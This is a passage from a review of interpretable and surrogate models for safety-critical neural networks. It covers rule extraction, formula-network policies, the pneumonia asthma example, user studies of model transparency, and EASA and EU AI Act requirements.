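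ACAS Xu's data is structured, but it has no noise because the lookup table gives a single best advisory at each grid point. The Rashomon argument therefore gives no reason to expect a simple, accurate model here, and Julian and colleagues didn't find one. Even their largest decision trees made more errors than a much smaller network. Insisting on a small tree in a system like this would mean accepting more wrong advisories.

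### Sparse additive networks

Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, present SparXnet, a network designed to be readable. It selects a few inputs, passes each through its own small network, and adds up the results:

$$F(x)=\beta+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,f_k(x_{j_k})$$

Here $x_{j_k}$ is the *k*th selected input, θ<sub>k</sub> is its weight and β is a constant. Each function *f*<sub>k</sub> depends on one number, so anyone can plot it and see, for example, that the predicted risk of heart disease rises sharply above a certain blood pressure. (Training doesn't always narrow each function down to a single input, which makes some models harder to read.)

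The table gives AUC on new data. XGBoost combines many decision trees into an accurate but opaque model. The single trees learned from the data, not from a network.

| Dataset | SparXnet | Ordinary network | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.899 | 0.887 | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.897 |
| Breast cancer | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| Credit risk | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.899 |
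| Customer churn | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.757 |
| Heart disease | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.950 | 0.945 | 0.789 |
| Rearrest | 0.703 | 0.668 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.625 |

SparXnet beat the ordinary network on five of the six datasets, but XGBoost beat SparXnet on all six. On four of them, logistic regression, a plain weighted sum of the inputs, did better than SparXnet and came within 0.005 of XGBoost. This supports Rudin's claim about structured data. On the other two datasets, income and credit risk, XGBoost was well ahead of logistic regression, and SparXnet closed roughly 60% of the gap. The results may overstate SparXnet's performance, because Ledent and Liu tuned its settings together with the random split between training and test data.

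The "guarantee" in the paper's title concerns learning from limited data, not the safety of any particular decision. The number of examples needed for a given level of performance grows in proportion to the number of selected inputs, but only logarithmically with the number available.

### Exact rules for large tables

*Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) presents TT-rules, a model that can be converted exactly into rules. Most exact conversions are impractical because there are too many cases to check. In TT-rules, each block of the network sees at most nine yes/no inputs, such as "more than 11 years of education". These have at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so a program can try them all and write the block as an exact logical rule. The model then adds up the weights of the rules that apply. Its output is identical to the trained network's,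 unless the engineer removes near-duplicate rules afterwards.

TT-rules had an AUC of 0.906 on the Adult income data, compared with 0.913 for XGBoost and 0.902 for an ordinary deep network. On a credit dataset, all three scored between 0.800 and 0.802. On a medical dataset with several possible outcomes, TT-rules was 58.4% accurate and the deep network 60.3%.

The method also works on tables with more than 20,000 columns of gene data. On one lung-cancer task, its error was 0.029, close to a deep network's 0.028 and well below a linear model's 0.092. On another cancer task, its accuracy was 83.48%, only slightly above a linear model's 83.33%.

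These models are exact but not always readable. They used 1,064 rules for the lung-cancer task and 9,472 for the other task. Even for Adult income, a large version had 288 rules, while another rule-based method matched its accuracy with 16. Benamira and colleagues show a small version with four learned rules that reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for a random forest. One rule concerns people born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua and can only lower the predicted income. A reviewer would see this immediately and could decide whether to keep the rule.

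### Policies that are easier to check

For a policy, the original network may be useful even if it is never deployed. Decision trees are difficult to train gradually by trial and error because small changes to a tree's questions often leave every decision unchanged. A network can learn the task first, then provide labelled examples for training a simpler model, as in VIPER.

Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, trained policies this way. In a *formula neural network*, each inner unit joins yes/no conditions with "and" or "or". A final layer gives each formula a weight for each action, and the policy chooses the available action with the highest total. The researchers tested the policies on 26 planning problems, such as driving a truck along an icy road. They trained some formula networks to copy the teacher's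 chosen action and others to copy its scores for all the actions. They then gave a solver 24 hours to determine whether each policy could ever reach an unsafe state.

| Policy | Runs reaching the goal | Runs ending in failure | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula networks copying actions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
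| Formula networks copying scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The formula networks that copied actions performed about as well as their teachers, and the solver finished more than twice as many checks on them as on the teachers. In one case, checking time fell from 22,528 seconds for the teacher to 43 seconds for a formula network that copied its scores. But most of the completed checks showed that the policy was unsafe. Many of the teachers were unsafe too. Of the 21 whose checks didn't finish, 18 had dangerous runs in simulation. In one transport problem, a formula network was safe though its teacher wasn't.

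These policies are easier to check than to read. The formulas in the table's networks averaged six to eight conditions, but each network had 128 to 512 logical units, and the action depends on a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Putrich and colleagues compare the policies only with their neural teachers, not with extracted trees.

Some tree policies learn directly from the task without a teacher. König and colleagues trained trees this way on CartPole, and before the extra safety training, these trees scored almost as well as Vasic and colleagues' best extracted surrogates. But the studies used different models and training, and CartPole is too easy to separate the two approaches. A fair test would need a harder task and the same size limit for both kinds of tree.

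### The asthma rule

An inexact surrogate can still help find faults. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Rudin accepts that "even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

Researchers found a better-known fault in the mid-1990s, when they were predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a less accurate rule-based model, trained on the same data, learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

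The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. If hospitals used a model that relied on this pattern to decide whom to admit, they could send some of the most vulnerable patients home.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have tested this by changing only the asthma entry in patients' records and running the networks again. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but not what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain, so they chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could fix that by changing the weight on asthma.

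Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data with a readable model that adds up a separate function for each input and for a few pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on this dataset, so the readable model roughly matched them.

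The readable model again associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had missed the latter two patterns.

#### Why seeing the fault doesn't fix it

Suppose the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented value) for a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%. The model then predicts 7.6%, compared with 10% if the term is deleted and 13% if it is changed to +0.3. The data can't show which is right for untreated patients, because most patients with asthma received intensive care. Caruana (2017) points out that collecting the correct data would be unethical, since doctors would have to withhold treatment. Someone therefore has to use medical knowledge to choose the value.

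A model corrected to treat asthma as dangerous would probably score worse on the usual accuracy test, because patients in the test data received the same care. Removing asthma from the data and retraining isn't a reliable fix, because related inputs such as wheezing could take over some of its effect.

Someone also has to notice the fault. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, but a harmful rule that sounded plausible might not. In a large model, nobody may look at the rule at all. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has 4,456 terms, and their paper examines the top six for each of three patients.

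## Do extracted rules help the people who operate or approve the system?

People might use a model's rules to predict its output, notice its mistakes or make better decisions, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. In controlled experiments, people who could see how a small model worked were better at predicting its output but sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes.

### What makes rules slow to read

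*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how the complexity of a rule set affects its readers. It used invented rules about which foods and medicines suit various aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables for an alien that is calm, or that is grumpy when it's raining.

Participants answered three kinds of question. They worked out what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether that answer would change if one fact about the alien changed (a counterfactual question).

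The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk but analysed results from 367, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already do the task fairly well. The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of complexity on how long people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, food |
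|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

Going from 2 lines to 10 adds about 9 seconds at these rates, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of length was clear only for medicines. (The paper's text attributes this result to the food questions, but its table shows the opposite.)

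A new concept here is a combination of conditions that several rules use. In a collision-avoidance system, "urgent" might mean "closer than 3 km and closing faster than 40 m/s". Naming the combination makes the rules shorter, but participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time. Replacing long conditions with named features may therefore make rules slower to use, though pilots might not have this problem with terms they already know.

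Neither length nor new concepts had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty showed up as extra time because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. A pilot with only a few seconds to respond can't take extra time, so rules that only slowed these participants could cause errors in a cockpit.

Counterfactual questions did cause more errors than questions that asked people to predict the recommendation. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high for rules about medicines, and less than a fifth as high for rules about food. Accident investigators often ask counterfactual questions, and LORE's counterfactual rules were also much less faithful than its main ones.

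The form of the rules also affects how well people can use them. Lage and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people worked faster and more accurately with unordered rule sets than with ordered rule lists. People in the cited studies also preferred trees that test one input at a time to trees that test weighted sums. That preference can conflict with fidelity, since the exact braking rule needs a weighted sum.

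### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

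In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment in New York, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model, which adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

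The model overpriced apartments with too many bathrooms, valuing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. Participants who saw the model's weights had all the information they needed to notice this, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of participants who saw no weights.

The later experiments changed the conditions to find out why:

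| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Did seeing the weights make people correct the mistake less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices ten times lower | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimate before seeing the model | no clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | no guess about the model's prediction | yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | message pointing out the unusual apartment | no clear difference |

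One possible reason is that people who could predict the model well had already fixed on its inflated price before giving their own. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which removed the step of predicting the model's price. It disappeared when a message told participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This supports the researchers' other explanation, that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

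Too much detail also hurt performance on ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight of the model's weights were the worst at predicting its output and at estimating prices. The researchers noticed this only after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the results of the tests they had planned.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their judgement before showing them the model's prediction, and hiding the model's workings until they ask to see them. A collision-avoidance system cannot wait for a pilot's judgement, but it could flag an encounter unlike those in its training data. That warning might help the pilot more than a list of rules on the same display.

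Readable weights did help the researchers find the fault. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue it. They had time to study the model and were looking for an input it would get wrong. Engineers and approvers are in a similar position before deployment, so rules that distract an operator could still help them.

These participants used a linear model, not if-then rules, and the weights they saw were exactly those of the model. A surrogate adds its own errors. If a pilot applies its rules correctly with probability *q* and its fidelity is *φ*, then

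$$\Pr[\text{pilot predicts the network correctly}]\ge q+\varphi-1$$

because both steps succeed unless at least one fails. With *q* at 95% and *φ* at 98%, the pilot predicts the network at least 93% of the time. But fidelity, and with it this minimum, can be much lower for the turns alone.

### Evidence from professionals

Both sets of experiments used members of the public. Trained operators know the domain, but they also work under time pressure and may come to rely on a system that is usually right. More trust in a system is also not evidence of better decisions. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and others, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or absent explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust.

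*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) also addresses this problem. It comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, and cites a 2026 paper by Carvell, Thomas and others on human-in-the-loop testing of AI agents for air traffic control. To show that extracted rules help, such a test would have to compare controllers with and without the rules and include cases where the network is wrong.

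### How many rules can a person use?

No experiment has established how large a rule set can be before people can no longer use it. The largest sets that Lage and colleagues tested had ten lines, and participants could use them, though more slowly than shorter ones. Wong and colleagues' participants saw only five features at a time and still often failed to predict the sparse model's output. Extracted trees can be far larger. Those that Farooq and Iqbal fitted to their drones' networks had 1,800 questions each.

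How easily a person can read a tree depends on whether they want to understand one decision or the whole tree. Farooq and Iqbal's trees are 15 levels deep, so a person can trace any single decision through at most 15 questions. Reading a whole tree means reading about 1,800 such paths, which would take 30 hours per drone at one minute each. A certification team could spend that long, but it would also have to notice a dangerous rule among 1,800 ordinary ones, and participants in a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues overlooked a fault in a model with two weights.

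Farooq and Iqbal's remedy is an extract of 8 to 15 nodes that covers likely collisions and is short enough to read. But a single path through the tree can contain 15 questions, so the extract may show only one or two ways to reach a collision. It also leaves out more than 99% of the tree, so the auditor may never see the part where a drone makes the decisive mistake.

The fidelity of the whole tree is weak evidence that such an extract is accurate. These trees disagree with the networks on 2.1% of decisions, so an extract that covers 2% of decisions could be wrong about all of them and the overall disagreement could still be 2.1%.

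Showing an auditor an extract of the tree is reasonable if the auditor also gets the extract's fidelity, its coverage and the criterion used to select it. A program should also check the rest of the tree, as PRISM did for the drones. The extract then helps people understand a particular danger, but it isn't evidence that the other 99% of the tree is safe.

### What aviation regulators ask for

According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), EASA distinguishes between explanations for developers, for end users, and for the people responsible for governance and maintenance. EASA treats explanations for end users as a matter of human factors, and the other two kinds as part of AI assurance, the process of producing evidence that the system works as intended.

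In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation should suit "the safety and operational context". The agency also warned that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human in the loop isn't enough. It suggested that authorities ask how the applicant has handled alerts, explanations, overrides and training, and whether the human's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong. The apartment experiments show why an applicant should answer these questions with user tests.

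EASA asks for different evidence about the network itself. Christensen and colleagues list limits on how much performance can drop on new data, verification against formal requirements, and proof of stable behaviour across all operating conditions, including unusual ones. They add that testing alone can't meet these objectives, and the same is true of fidelity measured on a sample. A rule that a solver has proved about the network itself, like those from Prophecy, fits these objectives much better.

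Most of this is still guidance or a proposal:

- **March 2024:** EASA published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, which covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. The agency describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.
- **November 2025:** EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, known as NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, they respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act.
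- **June 2026:** EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says that it adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, the family of methods that work with explicit rules and logic.

*EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

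The additions in Issue 3 matter for extracted policies because VIPER imitates networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA also reports that some applicants are moving back towards rule-based AI because of aviation's high safety standards. Rule-based AI would avoid the fidelity gap if the rules themselves controlled the aircraft.

An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, is also late. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in mid-2027.

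### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act deal with explanations. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, using any available interpretation tools, and must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on it. An extracted rule list could be one of these tools, but it would work against the article's purpose if it made users overlook mistakes.

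Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, so it wouldn't entitle a crash victim to the rules of a collision-avoidance network. It also applies to one decision at a time, so a local explanation might be enough.

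*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026. The obligations for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028.

The act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to aircraft. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the EU must instead take them into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. The details of what an aircraft manufacturer has to explain will therefore come mainly from EASA's specifications.

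### Road vehicles and medical devices

For road vehicles, the main document on AI safety is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It calls for an assurance argument, a structured, evidence-based case that the AI system is acceptably safe for its intended use. A manufacturer could include a surrogate in this argument, but would have to justify applying results about the surrogate to the network.

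In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and its Canadian and UK counterparts published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles even if its device uses a neural network that nobody can read.

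Explanations matter more for some clinical decision-support software, which US law exempts from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. If the explanation came from an unfaithful surrogate, clinicians would be reviewing reasons the software hadn't used.

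### Could a regulator accept a surrogate as evidence?

Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act don't mention surrogate models or set a minimum fidelity, and neither does EASA's September 2026 paper. A single threshold would be of limited use, because the surrogate in the earlier example would meet a 98% requirement despite failing to match two in five of the network's turns. A regulator would need to specify the distribution of inputs and set separate limits for the outputs and situations that matter most.

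More general standards do treat explanations as something to evaluate. *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), an international specification, covers both methods for evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations and the role of explanations in verifying the whole system. It is also meant for developers who add an explanation method to an existing model.

EASA's principle for AI-based tools suggests how a regulator might treat a surrogate. If an aviation organisation fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal approval (*qualification*). If the organisation relies on unverified output for a safety-related activity, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

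Suppose a manufacturer uses a surrogate tree to find encounters in which its network might turn the wrong way, then runs the network on each one. The tree only suggests tests, and the network's output shows whether each suspected error is real. Under EASA's principle, the tree might not need qualification. But if the manufacturer cites a proof about the tree as evidence that the network never turns the wrong way, the argument depends on the tree matching the network. The manufacturer would then have to assure both the tree and the program that produced it. EASA doesn't discuss this case, so applying the principle to surrogates is an inference.

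No published approval or safety case appears to rely on rules extracted from a neural network. The experts who reviewed Prophecy's rules for ACAS Xu were taking part in research, not certifying an aircraft. Christensen and colleagues propose a way to meet one of EASA's objectives without a surrogate.
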